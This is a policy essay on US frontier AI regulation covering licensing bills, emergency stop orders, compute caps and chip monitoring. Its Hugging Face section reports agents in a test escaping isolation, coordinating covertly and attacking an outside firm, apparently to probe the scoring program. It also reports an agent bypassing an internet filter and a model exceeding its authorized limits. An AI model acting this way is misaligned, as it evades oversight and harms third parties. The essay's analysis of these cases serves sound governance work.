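| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Superintelligence permanently, advanced development until rules exist, then release without approval | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence | Up to 20 years in prison, and a "corporate death penalty" |

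Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025) on September 29, 2025. The bill would require developers of systems trained with more than 10^26 operations to join a testing program at the Energy Department and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. They could not release a system until they complied.

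Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes this as compulsory government testing before a model reaches the market. Unlike a licensing system, the bill gives the department no power to reject a model that does badly, so a developer that cooperated fully could release its model the day after receiving an alarming report.

The duty to cooperate begins before release, because the bill covers anyone who has taken steps to start a training run. The department could therefore demand the weights of an unreleased model. But it could not stop the company from using that model internally, because the bill defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the developer's custody.

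Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) calls the bill a de facto regulatory scheme that would certainly grow into active regulation. That is plausible because the department would have 360 days to recommend a permanent system, including licensing requirements, to Congress. It would also have to develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence, possibly including nationalization. Legisletter's *S. 2938* (2025) lists no action on the bill since the Senate sent it to committee the day it was introduced.

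The second bill grew out of a 269-page draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released on June 4, 2026, and later split into parts. The House received the part on frontier safety, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), on July 23, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) dates the bill to June, probably because of the earlier draft, and counts 11 cosponsors by mid-November.

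The FRONTIER Act would license auditors rather than models. A frontier developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over the previous three years would have to hire an auditor licensed by the Commerce Department. The auditor would judge whether the company's precautions were good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Illinois's auditors will have the much easier task of checking whether a company followed its own framework.

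The federal auditor would report at least every six months and recommend changes, and the company would have to describe how it planned to respond. The act sets no fine for rejecting its recommendations, but the Commerce Department would have to write rules on when corrective action becomes mandatory.

Most of the act's other duties resemble those in the state laws, including published frameworks and incident reports within 72 hours. Its main new power is the emergency order. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, internal use or release of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", in these stages:

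1. The Secretary issues a provisional order on a preliminary judgment, normally after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. It lasts no more than 45 days.
2. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing. The Secretary must then rule within 30 days of the request and must show adequate evidence for the order.
3. The Secretary can issue a final order for 90 days, and can renew it only by finding again that the danger is imminent.

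The Secretary could thus stop a model for up to 135 days before needing a renewal. Courts could block a provisional order only on constitutional grounds. The order would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its output.

This power applies only if the risk is catastrophic, by roughly the same definition as in California's law, and "present or impending". An auditor could find a company's precautions inadequate without finding a danger that met this standard.

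Trahan was rewriting the bill in November, according to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues summarize. Her new version would expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might proceed without him.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further. Sanders's office announced their bill on September 3 in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, and they introduced it on September 23. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), the bill would pause development of the most advanced systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Developers would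 then need federal approval before deploying such systems. The department would also monitor models throughout their development and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to resist shutdown.

Only this bill would create a true license for AI models, but the line between what it would license and what it would ban is hard to draw. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence partly as AI that can match or exceed human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", which someone could argue today's models already do. The later announcement, published in the Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, refers instead to AI that exceeds humans across "most domains". Crowell & Moring lists further criteria, including the ability to speed up AI research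 and to enter secured computer systems without authorization. The vaguer the final definition, the more freedom the department would have to decide which models can apply for approval and which are illegal.

Neither chamber appears to have voted on any of the three bills by December 1, 2026. Obernolte had hoped for a House vote that month on a combined package, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Bills that have not passed will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers, but Trump could veto what they pass.

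### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring program worked. The attack ran from July 11 to 13, and Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16. OpenAI found on July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible, according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

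A release license would not have prevented this, because the harm came from a test inside the company. It might even lead to more such tests, since developers would have to show what their models can do before getting approval. Licensing therefore needs rules for the tests themselves, including what the agents can connect to and who can stop them. A license for internal use could contain those rules.

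Licensing would still depend on someone noticing that the isolation was weak. OpenAI had meant to isolate its agents, so an inspector who only read the plans might have approved them. An authority would do better to have specialists try to break out of the test environment before a developer runs a powerful model in it.

The agents also ran on existing hardware, so a ban on new data centers beginning that summer would have made no difference. Under the FRONTIER Act, OpenAI would probably have had to report the incident by July 23 if the model was above the compute threshold. Unlike California's law, the act counts a loss of control as a reportable incident even if nobody is hurt. The Commerce Secretary could then have restricted further tests after finding an imminent risk of harm on the scale the act defines as catastrophic. This might have prevented a second attack, but it would have come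 too late to prevent the first.

In the following weeks, OpenAI delayed its largest planned reinforcement-learning run until August 28, in addition to the two-week training pause connected with Astra. Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks.

Then, on September 20, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a filter on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot. According to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use involving its most capable models. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits in internal tests,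 as reported in Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026).

Opponents of licensing can fairly point out that OpenAI paused without a law requiring it. But the pauses weaken the claim that a frontier developer could not survive waiting a few weeks for permission. OpenAI also decided for itself when it was safe to continue. It restarted its largest run in late August, and within a month an agent in one of its training runs had escaped another control. Under a license, OpenAI would have had to convince someone outside the company before restarting. That person might have made the same mistake, but would not have had customers and investors waiting for the next model.

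### Permission in advance or the power to stop

Licensing and emergency orders can restrict the same activities. The main difference is that a developer who needs a license must wait until officials approve it, while a developer subject only to emergency orders can continue until officials issue one.

Suppose developers plan 20 models in a year, one of which is dangerous, and each review takes three months. Licensing delays the 19 harmless models by a combined 57 months so that officials can examine the dangerous one before anyone uses it. That delay is worthwhile if the harm would be catastrophic and irreversible, but not if the developer could fix the problem after the first complaints. A stop power avoids most of the delay but works only if officials learn of the danger in time. The attack at Hugging Face had ended a week before OpenAI linked it to its own agents.

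Licensing also gives officials information they might not otherwise get, because a developer has to provide evidence to proceed. Trump signed an executive order in June that set up a voluntary process for sharing models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. A developer that declines to take part can still release its model.

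A stop power also requires an official willing to use it. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* quotes Trump telling the United Nations in September, "We will only encourage superintelligence." A Commerce Secretary whom Trump can fire might never issue an emergency order. Under a licensing law, the same official could approve every application, but would have to take responsibility for each approval.

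A licensing authority cannot anticipate everything that users will do with a model. Daniel Ho of Stanford, quoted by Biometric Update on the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, said that testing before release is "not enough" and should be combined with reports of harm afterwards. The authority would therefore also need the power to suspend a license, which amounts to a power to stop the system. To obey a suspension, the developer must be able to shut its systems down. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill described in WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, would require developers of advanced systems to maintain that ability.

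Crowell & Moring adds that the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown under the Kill Switch Act after certain catastrophic incidents. This could conflict with the FRONTIER Act, which would allow federal officials, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk only through that act's own emergency orders. If Congress passed both, it would need to expressly exempt Homeland Security's power from that limit.

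### Large companies and weak regulators

A license requirement could entrench the largest developers. An application that cost $10 million to prepare would add 1% to the cost of a $1 billion model, but 14% to the cost of a training run of 10^26 operations, which Heim and Koessler estimated at $70 million. Large companies could also persuade an authority to adopt their own methods as the standard, which would hurt rivals that work differently.

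However, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) counts only five to ten American firms that build frontier systems, at a cost of hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. Most startups would never need a license, and the cost of computing already keeps them out of this market. Anderljung and colleagues suggest subsidies for smaller applicants. These are good replies as long as the law covers only frontier models, but a fixed compute threshold would soon cover other models too.

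Regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees, is a more serious problem. Officials would depend on developers for information about their models, and some would hope to work for those developers later. The industry's support for licensing also invites suspicion. OpenAI published a summary of the proposal that Anderljung and Barnhart make in *Frontier AI regulation*. A commenter on a LessWrong post about the paper warned that loud industry calls for regulation could backfire because people may assume ulterior motives. Anderljung and colleagues recommend waiting periods before regulators can join the companies they supervised, rotation of staff and a role for other interest groups in writing the rules.

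The FRONTIER Act would require auditors to be independent of the AI industry, and an auditor could lose its license if it missed serious weaknesses. But the act would protect auditors from lawsuits over catastrophes unless they committed willful misconduct, and developers would choose and pay their auditors. At most a handful of companies would be large enough to need an auditor, so an auditor that lost a single client might lose much of its income. Congress could reduce the pressure to please clients by having the Commerce Department assign auditors to companies.

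That would not help if the department had a conflict of interest. Lau and colleagues report that House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with the Commerce Secretary's family influenced his decisions about Megaspeed. The department says it followed proper procedure.

An authority would also need staff who understand the models nearly as well as the developers do. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would give the Energy Department 90 days to establish a program whose testers match "sophisticated malicious actors", but the bill provides no new funding, according to Chemical Facility Security News. The department does have experience in national security research and runs some of the world's most powerful supercomputers.

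Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the June draft offered $300 million over three years to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. This Commerce Department office already works voluntarily with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer needs a licensed auditor only if its spending reaches a threshold, and $300 million is 3% of that threshold over the same three years. The act funds only the registration of developers, through fees.

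A shortage of experts would do more damage under licensing than under a stop power. An understaffed office with a stop power would miss some dangers, while an understaffed licensing office would either delay every model or approve models it doesn't understand. This is a good reason to license only a few activities at first, such as the internal use of models with severe hacking ability, and to add others as the staff grows.

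### Delay and open weights

Licensing would sometimes delay products that people need, including models that help software companies fix flaws. If open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about three months, as Epoch AI estimated in 2025, a three-month review could use up defenders' whole head start over attackers. An authority could let selected defenders use the model during the review, much as OpenAI planned to introduce Astra's advanced cybersecurity functions.

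A legal deadline would also help, but the law must specify what happens when the authority misses it. If approval is then automatic, an overwhelmed authority will let dangerous models through, and if it isn't, the deadline will do little to prevent delays.

Permission in advance is most useful for open-weight models, because nobody can recall them after release. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill counts open-source release as deployment. A FRONTIER Act order would bind the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly worked with them on the forbidden activity, but not a stranger who already had the weights and acted alone.

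An authority reviewing an open model would have to consider everything that others could do to it, including removing its safeguards, so a cautious official might refuse nearly every application. Researchers and small companies that build on open models would then depend more on a few closed developers, adding to the worry about entrenchment.

Anderljung and colleagues suggest a fairer test, which is whether access to the model adds significantly to the harm people could do without it. An authority could then approve an open model that was no more dangerous than those already available. The drawback is that each powerful model released abroad would make it harder to refuse the next one, although refusing it would also achieve less.

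### Which government would decide?

A federal system would also have to settle what the states can still do. In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order directing the Commerce Department to withhold some of the money in a $42.5 billion broadband program from states whose AI laws the department considered onerous. A president cannot repeal a state law by order, so this put financial pressure on states without strictly preempting their laws. Broadband Breakfast reported in June that the administration's effort had stalled in the courts. Congress could override state laws directly, but in 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill.

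Obernolte and Trahan's June draft would have stopped states from regulating how developers build AI for three years. The FRONTIER Act's preemption clause covers fewer subjects but has no end date. Under it, states could not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers about disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits or incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office names the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as the clause's targets. The word "new" could lead to a lawsuit, because California could argue that its existing duties are not new.

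The clause would also leave gaps in regulation. The act's duties apply only to developers of models above 10^26 operations, a threshold the Commerce Department could raise but not lower, while the restriction on state law covers developers of every size. If a small company built a dangerous model with 10^25 operations, the act would not require it to disclose its tests and would stop states from requiring it. States probably could not create their own AI licenses either, since the clause covers requirements to get approval before developing or releasing a model. The act also sets no later date for preemption to begin but gives large developers at least a year to publish their frameworks, so state rules could be blocked before that duty takes effect.

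Power would move mainly from state agencies to the Commerce Department. California's Office of Emergency Services could no longer demand summaries of risks from internal use, and New York's new office could not add reporting duties. State attorneys general could no longer enforce their states' frontier laws, but they could choose to receive many of the federal reports and could sue under the federal act. Maximum fines would rise to $1 million per day of violation, but a federal suit over the same violation would pause the state's case.

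Trahan's redraft would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, so states could keep or pass stricter rules. Developers might face different requirements in different states, which Senator Ted Cruz calls a chaotic patchwork. His complaint is weak now because the three existing state laws are so similar, but it would become stronger if one state began to license models. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill has no preemption clause.

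State and local data center moratoria would probably survive either version of the FRONTIER Act, because both leave building permits to the states. Although the federal government controls nuclear reactor safety, the Supreme Court upheld California's moratorium on new nuclear plants in 1983 because the state had justified it on economic grounds. A state that paused data centers to protect electricity customers could make a similar argument, but it would be more likely to lose if it said it was trying to prevent an AI catastrophe.

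## Could a government cap computing itself instead of buildings?

A compute cap, which limits the operations or hardware anyone may use, lies between licensing and a moratorium. Licensing requires officials to judge each model, often with less expertise than the developer has. Under a cap, they enforce a number instead. A moratorium is much easier for officials to carry out than licensing, but it doesn't affect existing data centers, whereas a cap also applies to chips already installed. No country appears to have adopted a compute cap.

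### What a cap can limit

A government could cap the size of any one training run, the total operations a company performs in a year, or the hardware it holds. The choice would matter a great deal to a company like OpenAI. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had chips equivalent to about 1.7 million H100s, which could perform roughly 2×10^28 FLOP in a year at 40% utilization. The limits in this table are illustrative.

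| What the cap limits | Illustrative limit | What OpenAI could still do in a year |
|---|---|---|
| One training run | 10^26 FLOP | About 200 runs of that size, or fewer runs and a full service to customers |
| All operations in a year | 10^27 FLOP | Ten runs of 10^26 FLOP and nothing else |
| Hardware held | 8,000 H100-equivalents | One run of 10^26 FLOP and nothing else |

A cap on single training runs would take nothing away from customers, so it would probably be the easiest to pass. It would also leave the most room for evasion, since the ways to stay below a compute threshold would work here too. For example, Ansari points out that repeated attempts and long reasoning sometimes use as much compute as a small training run. A cap on training would not cover that compute.

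An annual cap on all operations would make companies choose between training models and serving customers. OpenAI has been using about half its compute for inference. On these chips, that half would come to 10^28 FLOP a year, ten times the limit in the table. A government could exempt inference, but then inspectors would have to tell it apart from training. That is hard during reinforcement learning, when a model spends much of its time writing answers, just as it does for customers.

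A hardware cap would be the easiest for inspectors to check, since counting chips takes less skill than counting operations, but it would also be the harshest. To make a run of 10^26 FLOP last a full year, the government would have to take away more than 99% of OpenAI's computing power, and the chips' owners would surely demand compensation. The cap would also have to limit computing power rather than the number of chips, or companies would buy faster chips.

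*Silicon Boundaries* (2026), a presentation on the University of Oxford's sustainable finance website, finds that the link between volume and impact is much less linear for computing than for carbon emissions, because computing's impact also depends on how people use the machines and how society responds. Nobody knows how much total computing would do more harm than good. This is a serious problem for annual and hardware caps, which count computing for a weather forecast the same as computing for a hacking agent. It matters less for a cap on single runs, because its supporters claim only that the largest runs are dangerous.

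### Where the proposals put the limit

Proposed caps differ by a factor of about a thousand. The strictest detailed proposal, a draft treaty that MIRI's Technical Governance Team published in late 2025, would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require monitoring of those above 10^22. Training GPT-4 took about twenty times the upper limit, so the treaty would ban training runs of a size that developers had already reached by early 2023.

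The MIRI draft would also require anyone with a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents to register it and keep it in a facility that inspectors could monitor. Sixteen H100s at 40% utilization perform 6.4×10^15 FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, so an unregistered cluster just under the threshold would need about five years to reach the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP.

Some other advocates would allow training up to about 10^27 FLOP, twice what Grok 4 used, and would also cap the speed of running a model at about 10^20 operations per second. Their training cap would allow most current products and mainly stop larger successors. *A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, would have an international body set compute limits and tighten them as algorithms improved. Ansari describes another plan, the "Global Compute Pause Button" of Ramiah and colleagues, which combines a register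 of chips with limits that the chips themselves enforce.

Before any cap, Belfield would create an International AI Agency to check countries' rules for frontier training, and a Secure Chips Agreement that would let only countries with certified rules import advanced chips. The agency would also promote research and share the benefits of AI, giving countries a reason to join besides avoiding a penalty. If governments later agreed on a cap, the same inspectors and chip records could help enforce it.

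Some environmentalists also want to limit AI. The Center for the Advancement of the Steady State Economy (CASSE), which opposes the pursuit of endless economic growth, is promoting a Limits to AI Act. Resilience's *Beyond a moratorium* (2026), a reprint of CASSE's article, presents the act as a way to put "meaningful bounds" on AI's threats to people and nature. The article cites both the danger of losing control of AI and data centers' energy use, water use and pollution. These concerns call for different limits, because a cap on the size of training runs would do little to protect a river, while a cap on electricity or water would protect a river or a power grid but still let developers get more computing from each megawatt.

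### Why a cap would have to fall

A fixed cap allows capability to keep growing, because developers learn to do more with the same compute. To hold capability constant, a government would have to lower the cap as quickly as efficiency improves. If efficiency grows by a factor of g each year, then after t years:

cap = original cap ÷ g^t

With threefold annual growth, the cap would fall to 1/243 of its original value after five years, so a cap of 10^26 FLOP would become about 4×10^23. At the start, a developer would need roughly 8,000 H100s, drawing nearly 12 megawatts, to reach the cap in a year. Five years later, 33 H100s would be enough. They would fit in five servers and draw about 50 kilowatts, as much as around 40 American homes.

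| Efficiency gain per year | Cap after five years | H100s needed to reach it in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7× | 7×10^24 FLOP | About 560 |
| 3× | 4×10^23 FLOP | 33 |
| 6× | 1.3×10^22 FLOP | 1 |
| 10× | 10^21 FLOP | 1, running for a month |

The cost of breaking the cap would fall too. Heim and Koessler estimate that a run of 10^26 operations costs $70 million, so a run 243 times smaller would cost about $290,000, even if computing got no cheaper. Belfield expected international governance to focus on the five to ten largest companies, because nobody else could afford frontier training. Under a cap that fell this fast, inspectors would have to watch universities, startups and fairly wealthy individuals within a few years. Belfield concedes that big improvements in algorithms would make his proposals much less compelling.

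He also thought that by 2030 a frontier training run might take 2×10^29 FLOP and five gigawatts, as much power as the largest nuclear plants produce. A run that large would be almost impossible to hide, but a cap that holds capability constant eventually requires inspectors to find a few servers in an office.

The cap might not have to fall quite so fast. If half of the efficiency gain depends on ever-larger runs, as some evidence on scale suggests, a cap would itself slow the gain to about 1.7-fold a year. But Barnett estimates that even very tight caps would have ruled out only about half of past innovations, which suggests that research would continue. Distillation could mean that the cap has to fall much faster than threefold a year, because it would have to stop people from copying existing models with little compute. To address this, the MIRI draft would also restrict research into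 more efficient training. The cap could then fall more slowly, but inspectors would have to monitor ideas and software, which are much easier to hide than chips.

A government could leave the cap where it is and accept some growth in capability. If efficiency triples every year, effective compute for the largest permitted run would grow 243-fold in five years, compared with about 760,000-fold if physical compute also kept growing fivefold a year. Inspectors would only have to look for large clusters. A fixed cap is therefore much easier to defend as a way to delay dangerous AI than as a way to prevent it permanently.

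### Finding the chips

To enforce any of these caps, a government first needs to know who has the chips. A register would give each advanced chip an identifier at the factory and record every sale, move and disposal until the chip was destroyed. Nuclear inspectors keep similar accounts of uranium and plutonium. Ansari rates a chip register as possible in the near term, meaning it needs engineering work but no fundamental research. As of 2023, fewer than two dozen factories made such advanced chips, so governments could begin with a short list of suppliers. Customs records can already reveal suspicious routes, but they don't identify individual chips.

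A register is weakest on chips sold before it began. Owners could declare those chips, and inspectors could check the declarations against manufacturers' sales records, but smuggled chips would not be declared. Someone in China with 100,000 undeclared H100s, less than a sixth of the middle estimate for smuggling through 2025, could reach 10^26 FLOP in a month.

Next, inspectors would visit the declared data centers and check the chips against the register. Ansari considers this feasible now, and arms control has long used such inspections. Visits take a lot of work, though, and an operator can start a prohibited run the day after inspectors leave. Belfield would therefore have the largest data centers send auditors detailed, anonymized reports of how much they use their chips. In one version, an auditor's computer sends mathematical challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't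 answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use, but not what it is working on.

Inspectors could also check where a chip is without visiting. A trusted server sends it a coded question and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be less than 1,500 kilometers away. According to Ansari, researchers think a few dozen servers could do this worldwide for less than $1 million over several years. Someone cheating could make a chip look farther away than it is by delaying the reply, but could not make it look closer unless another machine nearer the server answered in its place.

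Governments would look for undeclared data centers by monitoring power use and heat. Training the language model BLOOM, released in 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, according to Ansari. That averages 150 kilowatts, roughly what 100 H100s draw. An electricity meter can register a load of that size, but a climate simulation or a financial model can draw similar power. No published study measures how often power monitoring would raise a false alarm, and that rate matters a great deal if each alarm leads to a raid or a diplomatic dispute.

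### Checking what the chips did

A company can own its chips legally and still use them for a run above the cap. Cloud billing records are the simplest check. A provider could also add up each customer's chip-hours and warn the regulator as the total approached the limit. Customers could avoid detection by splitting a run among several providers, unless the providers shared their totals.

A stronger check would repeat part of the training. Ansari describes a proposal by Yonadav Shavit in which software on the chip periodically saves a snapshot of the model's weights and stores a digital fingerprint of it. The developer later hands over a record of the run, and inspectors repeat short segments on computers that both sides trust. If the results match the fingerprints, the record is probably accurate, and inspectors could use it to work out how much compute the run took. Researchers haven't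 yet shown that this method is both secure and efficient, and it covers only chips that run the software.

Modern chips, including Nvidia's H100, also have a protected area where code can run without interference from the machine's owner. A developer could use it to prove a fact about a run without revealing the model. However, Ansari reports that the current version works on one chip at a time, while frontier runs use many thousands. Intel's earlier version for ordinary processors had a series of security flaws, which is a bad sign for a system that a hostile government would have years to attack.

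The most ambitious proposals would build the cap into the chip. Ansari compares several designs:

- Existing counters. The H100 already counts its operations, so a manufacturer could add a maximum. This would be cheap, but engineers designed the counters for finding faults, and a determined owner could tamper with them through the chip's low-level software.
- Many small switches. Around 10,000 tiny circuits spread across the chip would each control an essential part of it. Each circuit has an allowance that runs down as the chip works, and it stops when the allowance runs out unless the regulator sends a new signed license. The circuits would take up less than 1% of an H100.
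- A sealed guard. A second processor in a tamper-proof case would monitor everything that goes into or out of the AI chip. It could erase its secrets or permanently disable the chip if someone opened the case. Nobody has published an estimate of how much it would slow the chip down.

A license could cover so few operations that the chip's owner would need a new one almost continuously. A regulator could then stop a model by withholding the next license. Under a gentler scheme, an expired license would cut a chip to 1% of its normal speed. Intel already sells processors with features that customers pay to unlock, so parts of this technology are in commercial use.

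| Readiness in Ansari's taxonomy | Methods |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Cloud records, facility inspections, rough power monitoring, export controls |
| Needs engineering but no new science | Chip register, checks on cloud customers' identities, location checks by software |
| Plausible, but without working prototypes | Metering on the chip, proof of training, built-in off-switches |
| Only an idea | Training runs that start only when several parties sign, limits on communication between chips |

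Existing tools can find large clusters and catch careless violations, but those that could stop a determined government from cheating are mostly still proposals. Leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip controls, and the new chips would take about four more years to become widespread, for a total of five and a half to eight years. If the cap started at 10^26 FLOP and fell threefold a year, by then a developer would need between one and 19 H100s to reach it. On-chip metering would be especially useful at that point because it works on a single chip, but it would not cover the millions of older chips still in service.

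### Training across many sites

A developer could try to avoid inspectors by spreading one training run over many small sites, none of which looks suspicious. Developers usually keep the chips together because they have to exchange updates constantly, but new methods need much less communication. Ansari reports that startups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections.

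These runs are still small. Training a model with 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens takes 6×10^22 FLOP by the usual formula, less than a thousandth of a 10^26 cap. Supporters can also reply that a register counts chips wherever they are, so an owner of 8,000 chips would have to explain them even if they were spread across 500 buildings. These replies work if the cap is high and the chips are registered. But if the cap fell threefold each year, after five years it would be only about seven times larger than that run, and a developer could assemble enough hardware from owners who each held a handful of chips.

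One proposal would limit advanced chips to less than a gigabyte per second when they communicate outside an approved group. Chips with this limit don't exist, and new training methods are making the limit less useful. Some capable models now run on consumer hardware, which a register of data center chips wouldn't cover.

### Privacy and the off-switch

People who use cloud computing have reason to worry about a system that monitors every large computation. Challenges that test only whether a chip is busy, and proofs that reveal only a total, would protect trade secrets and personal data fairly well, but they would not satisfy someone who objects to the government tracking chips at all. The loss of privacy also depends on the level of the cap. Monitoring would mostly affect large companies that already report to regulators if the cap were 10^26 FLOP, but it would reach ordinary research groups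 if the cap were 10^22.

Whoever controls a built-in off-switch could shut down another country's hospitals and banks along with its AI laboratories. Ansari considers this the main objection and calls it more political than technical. The usual reply is to require several governments to agree before anyone can disable a chip, but nobody has worked out such a system in detail. The governments would have to decide who holds the keys and what happens when one of them doesn't answer. If chips need regular approval to keep working and approval must be unanimous, any member could shut them down by withholding it. If chips keep working until every member votes to disable them, a country that cheats could veto the shutdown of its own chips.

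A cap can also concentrate power in whoever is exempt from it. Belfield favors moving frontier training into a joint project of the United States, its allies and private companies. He argues this would be safer, more secure and more legitimate than leaving the work to large technology companies or to one state acting alone. He may be right, but the project's members would hold the only models above the limit, and other countries might see the project as a way for them to keep racing.

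### Would China take part?

China is becoming less dependent on American chips, so it has less reason to accept a cap in exchange for them than it had when Belfield wrote in 2024. Ansari sees a related problem with on-chip controls, which are practical only while a few companies make nearly all the advanced chips. That period might end before the controls are ready.

Proponents reply that a treaty doesn't need perfect locks. Ansari argues for the standard nuclear inspectors use, which is to make tampering detectable rather than impossible. Each government would need to be confident of discovering a violation in time to respond, and the time available depends heavily on the cap. A hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s, drawing about 1.5 megawatts, would take eight years to reach 10^26 FLOP but only a month to reach 10^24. Inspectors would therefore have years to find it under the higher cap, but a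 very low cap, such as the one in the MIRI draft, would require them to find small clusters within weeks, in a country that may resist inspection.

The United States could still cap its own companies without China. A domestic cap would immediately cover most frontier AI development, but it would also threaten America's lead. A cap on individual training runs would threaten that lead more than a short construction freeze would, because companies couldn't offset the cap by moving spare chips into training.

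### More work than a construction ban

Officials can enforce a construction ban with very little technical knowledge, and they have about two years to notice someone building a gigawatt-scale data center illegally. A developer can start a prohibited training run in an afternoon, on machines that look the same from outside whatever they are doing. To enforce a cap on computing, a government would need continuous records, inspectors who understand AI training, and a process for changing the limit. It would also have to protect the secrets those inspectors learned.

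A cap on single training runs would affect far fewer people than a construction ban, which affects landowners, builders, utilities and cloud customers, including many with no connection to frontier AI. Only a handful of developers would come near a limit of 10^26 or 10^27 FLOP, and those that sell in Europe must already estimate their training compute for the European Commission. An American regulator could begin with those estimates, cloud billing records and occasional inspections, all of which are possible today. It would have much more work if Congress chose an annual cap, and still more if the limit fell every year.

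Some of this work would be useful even if Congress never adopted a cap. A chip register would cover more than the reports on large clusters that stopped when Biden's order ended, and it would help enforce export controls. Starting soon would make the register easier to build, because inspectors would later have to find every chip sold without a record.

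## Does a moratorium make stronger AI rules more or less likely?

A compute cap or a licensing system would need a new law, and Congress has passed neither. Many people who want slower AI therefore judge a data center moratorium partly by whether it would make such a law more or less likely. A freeze that delayed frontier models by only a few months could still be worthwhile if it led Congress to require licenses for dangerous ones. It could also do harm if it turned possible supporters of licensing into opponents.

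### Who loses when Congress does nothing?

Companies can now keep building data centers while Congress argues about AI. Under Sanders' bill, delay would hurt them, because only a new law could end the freeze. Oracle, Meta, Google, Amazon and Microsoft expect to spend more than $700 billion on American data centers in 2026 (Levy, 2026, *Here's all the ways that data center controversies have transformed the midterm elections*). With that much investment planned, they might accept federal approval of their models in order to build again.

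Even the threat of a freeze might have some of this effect. Representative Frank Pallone, the top Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, endorsed a national moratorium on June 24 (Siegel, 2026, *Pallone calls for national data center moratorium*). A month later, he threatened one if his party won the House (Siegel, 2026, *Pallone plots data center crackdown*). He wanted either guardrails on the technology or a halt to construction. Democrats have since won the House, and he may soon chair the committee.

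A weak point of the bargaining argument is that Congress would have to pass the freeze first. Supporters would need President Trump's signature or two-thirds of both chambers, and with that much support they could pass a licensing law directly. A freeze might still be easier to pass, because legislators can agree to stop construction without agreeing on what a licensing authority should test. But companies could end the freeze by accepting new rules or by persuading Congress to repeal it. Trump would probably sign a repeal and veto strict rules, so during his presidency companies would have good reason to seek repeal.

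Some states and cities have already frozen data center development, which they can do without Congress, but these freezes push companies to solve local problems. A federal law on AI models would not lift San Francisco's ban or restart New York's permits, so a developer facing those rules has a reason to offer quieter fans or pay for grid upgrades, but very little reason to accept inspections of its models.

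The AI Now Institute would instead use a time-limited national moratorium to let states, local governments and utility commissions write their own protections. Its plan would also bar federal law from overriding their authority over data centers. The plan doesn't depend on a bargain with the industry, and Congress could still offer AI companies relief from state laws on models, as the White House asked it to in March.

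A freeze would also hurt some companies more than others. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* cites early market commentary that finished data centers are becoming more valuable as local limits spread, and adds that their owners may be able to charge higher rents. From the left, Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* calls a moratorium "a massive strategic blunder for the Left" and argues that it would probably worsen the concentration of wealth it is meant to stop.

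If so, some of the richest companies would be in no hurry to end a freeze. It would put the most pressure on developers that need much more computing power than they have and rent most of it, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Those are also the companies a licensing law would regulate, so this objection weakens the bargaining argument less than it weakens the hope of spreading wealth.

### One ban, several reasons

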